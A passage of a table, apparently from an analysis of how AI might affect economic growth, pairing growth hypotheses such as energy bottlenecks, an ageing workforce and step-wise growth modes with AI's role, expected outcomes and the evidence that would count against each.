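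| Energy, materials or regulation bind | Make physical inputs cheaper and building faster, with governments changing the rules | A short boom that stops at the bottleneck | Rapid growth in physical output without cheaper energy or looser rules |
| An ageing workforce and slower gains in schooling | Supply the missing labour and skills | Productivity growth returns to its post-war rate, without further acceleration | AI fills these gaps widely, but productivity growth stays low |
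| TFP rises by constant amounts | Raise the amount added each year | A jump, then slowly falling percentage growth | Percentage growth rises for decades without a clear break |
| Growth moves in steps | Start a new mode of growth | A jump of unknown date and size, then steady growth | Growth rises smoothly with the size of the economy over several doublings |
| Growth is levelling off | Nothing that AI could do would restore acceleration | A possible short rise, then decline | World growth stays well above its 1960s peak of 5% and keeps rising |
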